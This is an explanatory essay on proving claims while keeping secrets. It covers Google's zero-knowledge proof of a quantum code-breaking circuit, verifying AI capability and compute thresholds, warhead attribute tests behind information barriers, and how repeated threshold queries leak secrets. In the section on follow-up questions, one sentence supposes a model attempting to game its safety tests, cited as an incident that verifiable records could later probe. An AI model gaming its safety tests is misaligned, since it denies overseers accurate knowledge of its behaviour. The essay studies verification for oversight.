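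Gidney also worries that someone could use force to get a solution that a proof keeps hidden, since a signed announcement identifies someone who has it. If quantum computers able to break codes already existed, he writes, it would be idiotic to prove that you alone knew how to make their attacks far more efficient. An AI developer that proves an unreleased model has a dangerous skill runs a similar risk, because thieves then know whose weights are worth stealing.

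The quick reproduction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the key technique was already public. A few months before the proof, Gidney's team had published a more compact way to multiply, the most resource-intensive part of point addition, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, Decoded Quantum Interferometry. According to Gidney, the team knew that anyone could work out what the proof concealed by reading the team's earlier papers and making the connection. Schrottenloher credits his main idea to an earlier paper that had applied it to polynomials. Long and colleagues trace the same record-and-replay method to Khattar and colleagues, and Tanuj Khattar also co-wrote Google's paper.

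The timing may be only weak evidence that the proof helped Schrottenloher. Gidney puts the earlier paper four months before the proof, and Schrottenloher published two months after the proof. If somebody was equally likely to make the connection at any point in those six months, there was a one-in-three chance that it would happen after the proof. Other groups were also working on the problem. A Chinese team posted its own compact method within days of Google's announcement, too soon for it to have been a response. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, notes that Schrottenloher had already co-written a design with very few qubits.

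Ivezic concludes that publishing a circuit's resource requirements while hiding its design is a contradiction in a field built on shared techniques. This one case can't establish that, because earlier published work already led to the answer. A secret whose ingredients nobody had published would be a better test, but such secrets are probably rare because, as Gidney observes, keeping one secret means keeping others. Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly.

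AI developers may be able to keep such a secret longer. A rival that learns that a model is possible still needs the chips, data and staff to train one, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer can design and test a quantum circuit of this kind. But the ideas behind a model spread in much the same way, through papers and researchers who change jobs.

### A forged proof

Google's proof also had an unrelated fault. In April, Trail of Bits produced a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's verification code accepted it, although no quantum computer could run that circuit. Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in Google's checking program. The program didn't confirm that the operations in the secret circuit were of a permitted type, so certain invalid codes made it carry out a gate without counting it. A second bug allowed a circuit to use the same qubit as both input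 and output of a gate, which erases information in a way that quantum mechanics forbids.

The bug made the proof system unsound, meaning that for about two weeks a cheat could have "proved" something false, but it leaked nothing about Google's circuits. Babbush and colleagues fixed it in a revised version on 15 April, and their scientific claims were unaffected.

Soundness still matters for disclosure because rivals learn only from proofs they have reason to believe. If a checking program would accept anything, a rival who knows about the flaw learns nothing when it accepts a proof. A rival who doesn't know about the flaw can be misled into pursuing a capability that nobody has.

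### Capabilities that need an outside judge

Google could prove its claim because a computer can test the circuit. A developer could likewise prove that a model has a capability that a program can score, such as solving mathematical problems with known answers. But experts or a laboratory would have to check whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, which makes zero-knowledge proofs hard to use for that capability.

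Chiesa and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution. In their example, a business partner can't have a laboratory test a secret drug molecule without a sample, but a sample could reveal the molecule's structure.

The October 2026 proof uses a table of random zeros and ones in place of the molecules. Each of its 2^m rows stands for a candidate molecule and each of its m columns for a test, with 0 meaning a pass. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and which row it is stays secret. Each row has a 1 in 2^m chance of being all zeros, so for large m a random table has no such row about 37 percent of the time.

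Now suppose the table has no all-zero row and the prover cheats. The cheat picks a row at random, pretends that its entries are all zero, and otherwise follows the honest protocol. A verifier that never looks up this row sees exactly what it would see if the row really were all zeros and the prover honest, so it can't tell the two cases apart. A reliable verifier must accept the honest prover and reject the cheat, so it has to look up the row, and it can't do that without knowing which row it is.

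The argument rules out zero knowledge and even the much weaker promise that the verifier cannot recover the whole secret. Giving the verifier more time doesn't help, and neither does a debate in which an opponent argues against the claim. But the theorem shows only that no method works for every claim of this type. Its proof uses test results as unpredictable as coin tosses, and some particular claims may be easier.

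Given standard cryptographic tools, signed answers work for every claim that depends on an outside source. The laboratory signs each question together with its answer, and the partner can then check the drug designer's proof with only the laboratory's public key.

For a dangerous AI capability, the signer might be a panel of biologists or a government institute. It would see part of the evidence hidden from the verifier, because it would see every question put to it, including whatever the model had written. Everyone else would have to trust it to sign only genuine results and to guard its signing key. The arrangement also doesn't hide the conclusion. A competing drug company that hears of the proof learns that some molecule hits the target, and may start looking for one.

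METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) divided its information in a similar way without cryptography. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Some removals were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

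A zero-knowledge proof could not simply have replaced METR here. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to combine it. No program can check a conclusion drawn from such evidence. Signed answers would at most let Anthropic prove that METR had reached the conclusion, which METR can confirm itself.

### Perplexity figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

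In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their capability figures without proof. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

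In practice developers quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p_i,

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over N tokens. Lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the best models so far. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37 percent. At 0.76 this becomes 47 percent, and at 0.69 about 50.

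Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the curve as showing little improvement in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Pre-training then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is further ahead still. A rival laboratory that had cut back on pre-training because it seemed to have stopped producing gains now knows that large gains are still available there, though not how OpenAI got them.

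This reading is not certain. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion, which he doubts, that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. He also notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

Competitors also can't simply place their own models on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and nobody outside has that test set. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that a naive comparison would also make Anthropic look further ahead than it is, because its models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict.

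Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarises his objections: loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

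His examples support the objection about reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 to o3's 149. This mismatch between loss and capability also protects a developer's secrets to some extent. A rival that saw only the loss of GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904 for both, would not have known that o1 was much more capable. oaoage adds that a rival can compare only the slopes of the two curves, since each company tests on its own code.

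Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He did not estimate how much either consideration mattered. Kaplan remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data and offered to collaborate on shared measures. None of his three objections was about what competitors could learn from the figures.

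If an agreement limited how low a model's loss could go, developers could prove compliance without publishing the loss itself. Suppose a competitor thinks the loss of OpenAI's best model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80. Learning which of ten equal intervals contains the loss would give the competitor 3.3 bits of information, whereas proof that the loss is still above 0.70 would tell it nothing new. Such a proof would also reveal no new achievement for others to copy. But it would cover only the models OpenAI had declared, so the other parties would still need a way to find any others.

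## How warhead inspectors chose thresholds that could be disclosed

After the Cold War, the US helped Russia build a store at Mayak, in the Urals, for up to 34 tons of weapons plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. Inspectors usually identify nuclear material by measuring the neutrons and gamma rays it gives off, but those measurements would also have revealed its mass and isotopic composition. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001), Russia classifies both. The US had similar secrets. Inspectors therefore had to confirm that a sealed container held weapon material without learning the material's mass, shape or exact composition.

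Engineers could hide the measurements behind an information barrier, but the inspectors would still learn whether the plutonium passed. So the two governments had to find claims about their plutonium that they could safely let the inspectors confirm. An AI developer makes the same kind of choice when it decides which compute bound or test score to prove.

### Inside the information barrier

From 1996 to 2002 the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed a system for inspecting plutonium that still had secret properties. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The working group first looked for an instrument that could measure without restrictions but could not extract anything classified. It found none, so it settled on sensitive instruments behind a barrier.

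The group also decided that the IAEA would accept secret forms of plutonium without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. It had considered verifying that each item was a warhead, or a part of a particular model, but judged that this would create far greater security problems.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the planned machine. Its computers have no hard drives, run programs from chips that nobody can overwrite, and keep secret data only in memory that goes blank without power. Operators control the machine with a few simple switches and get back only a yes or no. If anyone opens the shielded cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

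The machine also has an open mode, in which inspectors can test it on non-secret samples and see all the data. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode the machine is in, so inspectors have some reason to think it works the same way on a secret item.

The host country has to certify that such a machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to satisfy themselves that its lights reflect what is in the container, a step known as authentication. White (2012) observes in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that simple machines with an open design make both jobs easier. Authentication was still a problem when the Trilateral Initiative ended, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. The best test samples would have come from the secret stockpile, and inspectors could not examine those.

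### Four requirements for an attribute

The machine tests for attributes, which are properties that weapon material is expected to have. *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, compares this to calling something a duck if it looks, walks and quacks like one. Johnson sets four requirements for an attribute.

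A property that inspectors test must help separate the items an agreement covers from those it excludes, and it must be measurable in a reasonable time with practical equipment. The US designers had hoped to test for gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it, but they dropped the idea because their detectors found no clear sign of gallium even in samples known to contain it.

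The attribute must be open to negotiation, and the measurement must be limited so that the machine collects little beyond what it needs for the answer. The isotope test, for example, uses only a narrow band of gamma-ray energies.

The requirement about negotiation matters most for disclosure. Johnson points out that if the mere existence of a property is classified, negotiators can hardly discuss it with the other side. No information barrier helps, because proposing the test already reveals the secret.

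The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* records that in 1959 the US declassified the size, weight and shape of some thermonuclear weapons, but kept secret anything that revealed the existence of one narrower than 24 inches or lighter than 2,000 pounds. A year later the limits were 18 inches and 690 pounds. By 1988 the government was willing to admit that it could design one 8 inches across. An American negotiator who suggested "narrower than 20 inches" as an attribute in 1959 would have revealed that such weapons existed before anyone measured anything.

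### The thresholds of August 2000

On 16 August 2000 a Russian delegation at Los Alamos watched an American machine test a real pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The machine checked six attributes in about an hour, and the pit passed all of them.

| Attribute | Condition for a pass | What a pass left hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Its characteristic gamma rays are present | The amount |
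| Isotopes | Less than 0.1 as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 | The actual ratio |
| Mass | Over 500 grams | The actual mass |
| Age | Produced before 1997 | The year |
| Not oxide | Little sign of oxygen | The alloy |
| Symmetry | Within 15 percent of symmetrical | The shape and dimensions |

The isotope threshold took the most diplomacy. Plutonium-240 builds up while fuel sits in a reactor, and weapon makers want little of it. The public US definition of weapons-grade plutonium allowed up to 7 percent plutonium-240, a ratio to plutonium-239 of about 0.075. Russia considered its own definition sensitive, and it could have been different. Using the Russian figure as the threshold would have revealed it, and using the American figure might have revealed how Russian plutonium compared. The designers chose 0.1, which was neither country's definition. It was well above the ratio of the American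 material in the demonstration and well below that of reactor-grade plutonium, about 0.25.

This distance also protected the test from measurement errors. Johnson explains that measuring to within 1 percent would have taken far too long, so the designers accepted errors of perhaps 10 percent. An error of that size could turn a true ratio of 0.07 into 0.077, or 0.25 into 0.225, and neither would cross the threshold. If the threshold had been 0.075, the same error would have made the machine reject the genuine item.

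What does a pass reveal? Shea states openly that weapons plutonium in both countries contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. So every genuine item should pass, whatever its exact ratio x, and

p(x | pass, genuine) = p(x | genuine).

The inspectors came to check that the container doesn't hold reactor-grade plutonium, and they confirm this without learning anything new about the composition of Russian weapons.

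Russia could sensibly agree to a threshold of 0.1 only if its own weapons plutonium would pass, so the US learned from Russia's agreement, before any measurement, that the ratio was below 0.1. The parties could accept this because the threshold was so far from the secret ratio.

The US prepared for the mass threshold in 1999 by declassifying, with "no elaboration", the statement that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. The Russians therefore learned nothing new about the mass of an American pit from a pass in the demonstration a year later.

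The Trilateral Initiative used three of the six attributes, which were the presence of plutonium, the 0.1 ratio and a minimum mass. Its experts had still not set the mass threshold in 2001, and Langner and colleagues expected it to depend on the stockpile being inspected. The machine that Russia eventually built used a threshold of 2 kilograms. Applied to American pits, that threshold would have revealed more than the US had disclosed, since it had acknowledged only 500 grams.

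Passing a test with a higher threshold can reveal more about how much plutonium a warhead contains. The US has disclosed that the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Suppose an observer thinks that a newer pit is equally likely to contain any amount between 1 and 6 kilograms. Confirming that it contains at least 500 grams gives the observer no information about the mass, confirming at least 2 kilograms gives 0.32 bits, and confirming at least 5 kilograms gives 2.3 bits.

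### The cost of a loose threshold

A threshold far from the true value also lets through more items that should fail. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* mentions another declassified figure, that 4 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. On the mass test alone, a cheating host could divide that amount among seven containers and present each as a dismantled weapon. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, only one container could pass.

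The isotope threshold is loose too. Plutonium with 8 percent plutonium-240 would pass, although it falls outside the American definition of weapons-grade.

Using several attributes together makes cheating harder, because each of the seven pieces would also have to be old, metallic and symmetrical. But a combination can also have gaps. Johnson's example is plutonium from a planned American plant for taking pits apart, which would pass the tests for isotopes, mass and age, and possibly the one for metal. Only its shape would show that it was no longer an intact weapon part.

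Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, warn that a threshold too far from the real value makes the test irrelevant. They suggest that designers may have picked 500 grams partly because undeclared shielding makes a detector underestimate the mass. They favour using better instruments to set thresholds closer to the real values, because this would give inspectors more confidence. Closer thresholds would also reveal more about the weapon, so designers would still have to decide how close to set them.

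Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors may be able to spot a fake with fairly high certainty but cannot prove that a weapon is genuine without opening it, which no host will allow.

### A working machine that nobody used

By November 2001 the US and Russia were close to a model agreement under the Trilateral Initiative. The new Bush and Putin administrations had little interest in it, and Shea later wrote that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The parties closed the project in 2002.

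Russian and American laboratories finished the machine anyway and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the American observers watched the measurements on video in the afternoons from a conference room outside the secure area. To check that the video was genuine, the Americans handed over unpredictable objects each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording.

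The laboratories had made four plutonium samples for the tests. A 3.5-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.07 correctly got three green lights. Two 1-kilogram samples, with ratios of 0.07 and 0.25, also gave the right pattern of lights. The fourth sample, at 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, was exactly on both thresholds, but it isn't among the measurements that Kondratov and colleagues describe. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the machine works away from its thresholds, where real items were supposed to lie, but it doesn't show how the machine treats borderline cases.

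Inspectors never used attribute tests at Mayak. Yan and Glaser report that Russia decided to store only plutonium it had already converted into non-secret forms. That protected its weapon designs completely. But Congress had asked for assurance that the plutonium came from warheads, and inspectors could not tell whether it did.

### Matching an item to a template

The main alternative to attributes is a template, a recorded fingerprint of a reference warhead. Inspectors compare later items with it, usually by measuring their gamma rays. The fingerprint can be small. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that uses only 16 numbers. The system grew out of equipment that the Pantex warhead plant has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in their containers.

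With templates, the parties don't have to negotiate thresholds, and experts generally consider templates harder to cheat. But the inspectors have to trust that the reference warhead, sometimes called the "golden warhead", is real. One solution Yan and Glaser describe is to pick it at random from warheads deployed on missiles. Someone also has to store the template securely between inspections because it contains design information, whereas an attribute test needs no such record.

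Unlike an attribute test, a template match also discloses that two items are of the same type. In a blind experiment, an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components. If inspectors had a template for each type, their list of matches would be an inventory of the arsenal by type, even if every measurement stayed hidden. An AI developer makes a similar claim when it proves that its public model is the one evaluators tested. The proof needs no threshold, but rivals learn from it that the developer has not replaced the model.

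### What a failed test discloses

A failed test can reveal more about an honest host's pit than a pass. If the observer in the earlier example trusts that the pit is genuine and sees it fail the 2-kilogram threshold, the observer gains 2.3 bits and learns that the pit contains less than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A machine with a separate light for each attribute also shows which attribute was missing. A single light for all the attributes would disclose less, but it would leave inspectors with less to investigate.

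A red light may have an innocent cause, such as broken equipment or shielding, which can lower the measured mass. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where no diagnostic information was available, and that took a long time to track down. They suggested a private display that would show error codes only to the host. Setting the threshold well away from the true value also helps, because fewer genuine items fail by accident.

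When a template test gives only a yes or no, a failure shows that the item differs from the reference but not how. One newer design can disclose more. Researchers at Princeton proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, in which a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead onto detectors. The host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the reference image, −T. A genuine item adds T, and the inspectors see a blank:

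−T + T = 0.

If an item has a different image, W, the inspectors see W − T, which shows where the two objects differ. This can happen even if the host presented the wrong container by mistake, because the zero-knowledge guarantee covers only true claims. The design was still at the proof-of-principle stage when Yan and Glaser described it in 2014.

### Thresholds for compute and capability

The isotope threshold worked because it lay in a gap between the ratios that weapons plutonium might plausibly have and those of reactor-grade material. A threshold for an AI claim should likewise be far from the developer's true value and from any other number that would reveal sensitive information.

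Suppose rivals think that a developer's largest training run used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and is equally likely to be above or below 3.2 × 10^25, and a treaty is meant to prevent runs of 10^28. These rivals would learn nothing about the run's size from proof that it stayed under 10^27, but they would learn one bit from proof that it stayed under 3.2 × 10^25. Rivals with other beliefs could learn more from the higher ceiling, so Sandia's worst-case metric doesn't help in choosing between the two. However, the higher ceiling would let the developer train a model with ten times as much compute as it has ever used and still comply.

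How a threshold was chosen also affects what it reveals. Suppose a developer's private tests show that its models become useful to someone making a pathogen once they score 62 percent on a biology exam. If the developer proposes 62 percent as the threshold, it gives rivals the result of that research. A round number, or one already in public law like the EU's 10^25 operations, reveals less. A developer with an unannounced capability has the same problem as the negotiator in 1959, because proposing a test for the capability would strongly suggest that its models have it.

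AI agreements may not have a wide gap in which to set a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold, but their training compute differs by a factor of only about 12. Developers also train models of many sizes in between, so almost any threshold that constrains someone will be close to a figure that some developer wants to keep secret.

The larger difference is that AI models change faster than stored plutonium, and they move towards their threshold. Radioactive decay changes the plutonium's isotope ratio by less than a tenth of a percent in ten years, and moves it away from the threshold. Suppose an agreement forbids models with a loss below 0.80, and a developer's best model is at 0.91. If rivals are already sure that no model is near the limit, they learn little from proof that this one complies. They would learn much more from the same proof for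 a later model at 0.81, because by then they would think a loss below 0.80 quite possible. The developer might be unable to give the proof for the model after that, because its loss could be below 0.80.

A compute ceiling can also stop preventing dangerous skills even if every developer complies with it. If training a model with a dangerous skill takes 10^28 operations when the parties sign, a ceiling of 10^27 rules it out. Once better methods reduce that to 10^26, developers can train such a model and still pass every check. The parties would then have to lower the ceiling, which brings it closer to the amount of compute developers actually use and gives rivals a new verdict to combine with the old ones.

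## What repeated threshold claims reveal together

Verdicts that are harmless one at a time can together give a secret away almost exactly. Suppose a rival knows only that a developer's largest training run used between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, and that it may ask the developer to prove the answer to any threshold question it likes. If the true figure is 3 × 10^26, five questions could go like this:

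| Question | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26? | Yes | 10^26 to 10^28 |
| Above 10^27? | No | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| Above 3.2 × 10^26? | No | 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Above 1.8 × 10^26? | Yes | 1.8 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Above 2.4 × 10^26? | Yes | 2.4 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 |

The rival started with a range whose top was 10,000 times its bottom, and after five questions the top is only 1.33 times the bottom. Each question halves the range on a logarithmic scale, so after n questions the top is 10^(4/2^n) times the bottom. Ten questions would place the figure within about 1 percent. This is possible even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. If the rival initially thought no part of the range more likely than another, no answer gave it more than one bit.

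The rival could do this because it chose each question after hearing the last answer. If an agreement allows questions only about powers of ten, the rival can learn that the run used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, but no more than that, however often it asks. Five thresholds fixed in advance divide a range into at most six parts, while five adaptive questions can divide it into 32.

Fixing the thresholds of one agreement doesn't help much if another agreement uses different ones. *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a secret number from 1 to 10. Asking whether it is at most 5 leaves five possibilities, whatever the answer. Asking whether it is at least 5 leaves four or six. But if both answers are yes, the number must be 5. A developer could narrow down the size of a run in the same way if it proved to one regulator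 that the run was small enough to be legal, and to another that it was large enough to count under a reporting rule.

Follow-up questions are also hard to rule out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about building verification into AI hardware, considers data centres that routinely produce verifiable records of most or all of their activities. The data centres could later use these records to prove claims about a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to game its safety tests. Nobody can write questions about a particular incident before it happens, so an agreement that permits such questions has to permit some adaptive ones.

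### Quantities that move

A fixed threshold protects a finished training run because the answer never changes. A developer's compute grows, though, and the date on which it crosses a threshold is new information. Suppose a developer passes 10^25 operations in month 3 and 10^26 in month 21. Its compute has grown tenfold in 18 months, which is a yearly growth factor of

10^(12/18) ≈ 4.6.

If growth was steady, observers can estimate the values for the months between claims, even though the thresholds are only powers of ten. They would estimate 3.2 × 10^25 for month 12 and expect the developer to reach 10^27 in month 39.

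Monthly proofs also give observers a precise figure each time a developer's compute crosses a threshold. Compute that grows 4.6 times a year grows about 14 percent a month, so when the verdict changes from "below 10^26" to "above", observers know that the developer has passed 10^26 by no more than 14 percent. Five adaptive questions about a finished run only narrowed its compute to a range spanning a factor of 1.33.

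This assumes smooth growth, which describes a developer's stock of chips fairly well but not its largest training run, which jumps in size each time a bigger one finishes. The first run above 10^25 might have used 9 × 10^25 operations, and the first above 10^26 might have barely passed it. If observers know only the two crossings and that the second run stayed below 10^27, they can conclude only that the largest run grew by a factor between 1 and 100. To narrow that range, they would need more crossings or outside knowledge, such as records of chip purchases. A state is likely to have some of that knowledge. Daley warns that even a sequence of aggregate attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments.

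The number of pass-or-fail answers limits how much a series of claims can reveal. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with which US banks could prove to their supervisors that a lending model meets set standards, such as fairness between racial groups. Each answer reveals at most one bit on average, so T rounds of k checks reveal at most T × k bits. Ten checks every quarter reveal at most 40 bits a year, which Uddin and colleagues consider far too little to reconstruct a model.

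That is reassuring for a bank worried about someone copying its model, but a rival may want much less than the model. Five bits were enough to work out how much compute a training run used. The 40 bits cover only the pass/fail results, and in the paper's security argument the verifier also sees the totals behind them.

The limit is looser than necessary for a quantity that only grows. Twenty-four monthly answers about one threshold have only 25 possible patterns, because the developer crosses the threshold in one of the 24 months or not at all. Together, the answers reveal at most about 4.6 bits.

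### Refusals that give the answer away

People who run statistical databases have long had to deal with questions that are harmless individually but revealing in combination. One method is query auditing. An auditor records every question and answer, works out what an observer could deduce from all of them together, and refuses a new question if the answer would reveal too much.

An auditor's refusal to answer can itself reveal the secret. Suppose a state lets an auditor answer questions about its three data centres unless an answer would reveal the exact number of chips at any one of them. The auditor discloses that they have 15,000 chips in total. A rival then asks how many chips the largest one has. An answer of 8,000 would be safe, because the rival wouldn't know which site has them. Only an answer of 5,000 would reveal a site's exact number, because all three sites would then have to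 be equal. So if the auditor refuses, the rival knows that every site has exactly 5,000 chips. Shmatikov gives this example with plain numbers in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, and credits it to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed the remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. The auditor decides whether to refuse without looking at the true data. It uses only the earlier questions and answers and the new question, all of which the observer already knows. It refuses if any numbers consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer dangerous. After disclosing the total, the auditor would refuse to give the size of the largest site even if the three sites had 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 chips. The rival could have predicted this refusal, so it learns nothing from it. The same reasoning applies to the simulator in a zero-knowledge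 proof. However, the auditor also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

An auditor that forbids only exact knowledge would let a rival become 99 percent sure. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, set a limit on the observer's confidence instead. A program keeps an estimate of what each observer believes, as a probability for every possible value of the secret, and updates it after each answer. It allows a new question only if

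P(s | earlier answers, a) ≤ t

for every possible secret s and every possible answer a, where t is the highest confidence that the owner of the secret will accept.

Their longer version, *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2013), describes Bob, who doesn't want advertisers to be more than 20 percent sure of his birthday. On day 260 of the year, an advertiser asks whether it falls within the next seven days. The program answers no, which leaves 358 possible days. The next day the advertiser asks again. The seven-day window has moved forward by one day, so a yes would mean the birthday is on day 267. The program refuses to answer, even though Bob's birthday is actually on day 270. If it refused only when the true answer was dangerous, the advertiser could infer from the refusal that the birthday was on day 267. Repeated questions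 about growing compute are dangerous for the same reason, although in that case the secret changes while the question stays the same.

After the first question, the advertiser's chance of guessing Bob's birthday is about 0.5 percent on average, but it would be about 14 percent if the answer were yes. The average would understate this risk, so Mardziel and colleagues apply the limit to the answer that would reveal the most.

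Belief tracking would be harder to use for AI agreements than for birthdays. The program needs an accurate estimate of what the observer believed at the start, and a developer knows much less about a foreign intelligence service than a website knows about the ages of its users. Mardziel and colleagues suggest keeping a list of possible beliefs and answering only if the limit holds for all of them. This works only for a short list, because a program that allowed for every conceivable belief would refuse every threshold question, much as Sandia's worst-case metric gives every threshold the same score. The 2012 paper also assumes that the secret stays fixed between questions. Compute grows, so the program would also have to track what rivals believe about the growth rate.

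A more basic problem is that a treaty cannot let a developer refuse to show whether it has complied. Query auditing would therefore be more useful before the parties sign than afterwards. Refusals under the 2005 rule depend only on what everyone knows, so both sides can calculate in advance which series of questions would reveal too much and leave them out of the agreement.

### What each defence costs the verifier

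Negotiators have simpler defences too, and each one takes something from the verifier.

| Defence | What it denies rivals | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Questions that close in on a figure | Follow-up questions about a suspicious case |
| A cap on the number of questions | Later, finer answers | Any check after reaching the cap |
| Wider bands between thresholds | Detail within a band | Early warning that a developer is near the limit |
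| Less frequent reports | Precise crossing dates | Prompt detection |
| Added noise | Certainty about any one answer | The same certainty |

Fixing the thresholds restricts the verifier least. If a treaty has one limit, the verifier mainly needs to know whether each developer is below it, and can learn that from a fixed threshold at the limit.

A cap is harder to agree on, because no calculation gives the right number. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year was only a partial ban, which left out underground tests. In the compute example that opened this section, three adaptive questions narrow the figure to within a factor of 3.2, while seven narrow it to within about 7 percent.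 A cap also lets a cheat wait until the verifier has used up its questions.

With wider bands, rivals and the verifier both learn about a developer's growth later. At a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, a developer takes 18 months to cross a band from one power of ten to the next, and three years to cross one whose top is 100 times its bottom. During that time, rivals learn little about its growth, but the verifier can't tell whether the developer has just entered the band or is about to leave it.

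Less frequent reports tell both rivals and the verifier less precisely when a developer's compute crossed the limit. At the same growth rate, compute rises by 14 percent in a month, 47 percent in a quarter and 360 percent in a year. When the verdict changes, a rival can place the figure only to within that percentage, and a violator can exceed the limit by as much before the next report is due. With quarterly reports, the developer's two crossings would be between 15 and 21 months apart, so observers could put its growth only between 3.7 and 6.3 times a year. With yearly reports, they would know only that it was at least 3.2 times a year, but a violator could have a model trained with more than four times the permitted compute before anyone noticed. As Daley points out, a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no warning.

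Noise works well for statistics about large groups. Differential privacy, the standard method, adds enough randomness that no single person's data can change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. If a survey of a million people finds 50,000 with some disease, an error of about ten either way, or 0.02 percent of the result, is enough for strong privacy (ε = 0.1).

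A compliance verdict concerns one developer, so noise that hides the answer from a rival also hides it from the verifier. Mardziel and colleagues calculate that with ε = 0.1, the answer to a yes or no question about Bob's birthday would be right about 52 percent of the time. A rival that thought yes and no equally likely would gain less than 0.002 bits from such an answer, but no government would sign a treaty based on it. If the answer were right 95 percent of the time, one honest developer in twenty would fail the check, and the same rival would still gain at least 0.71 bits by Condrey's lower bound.

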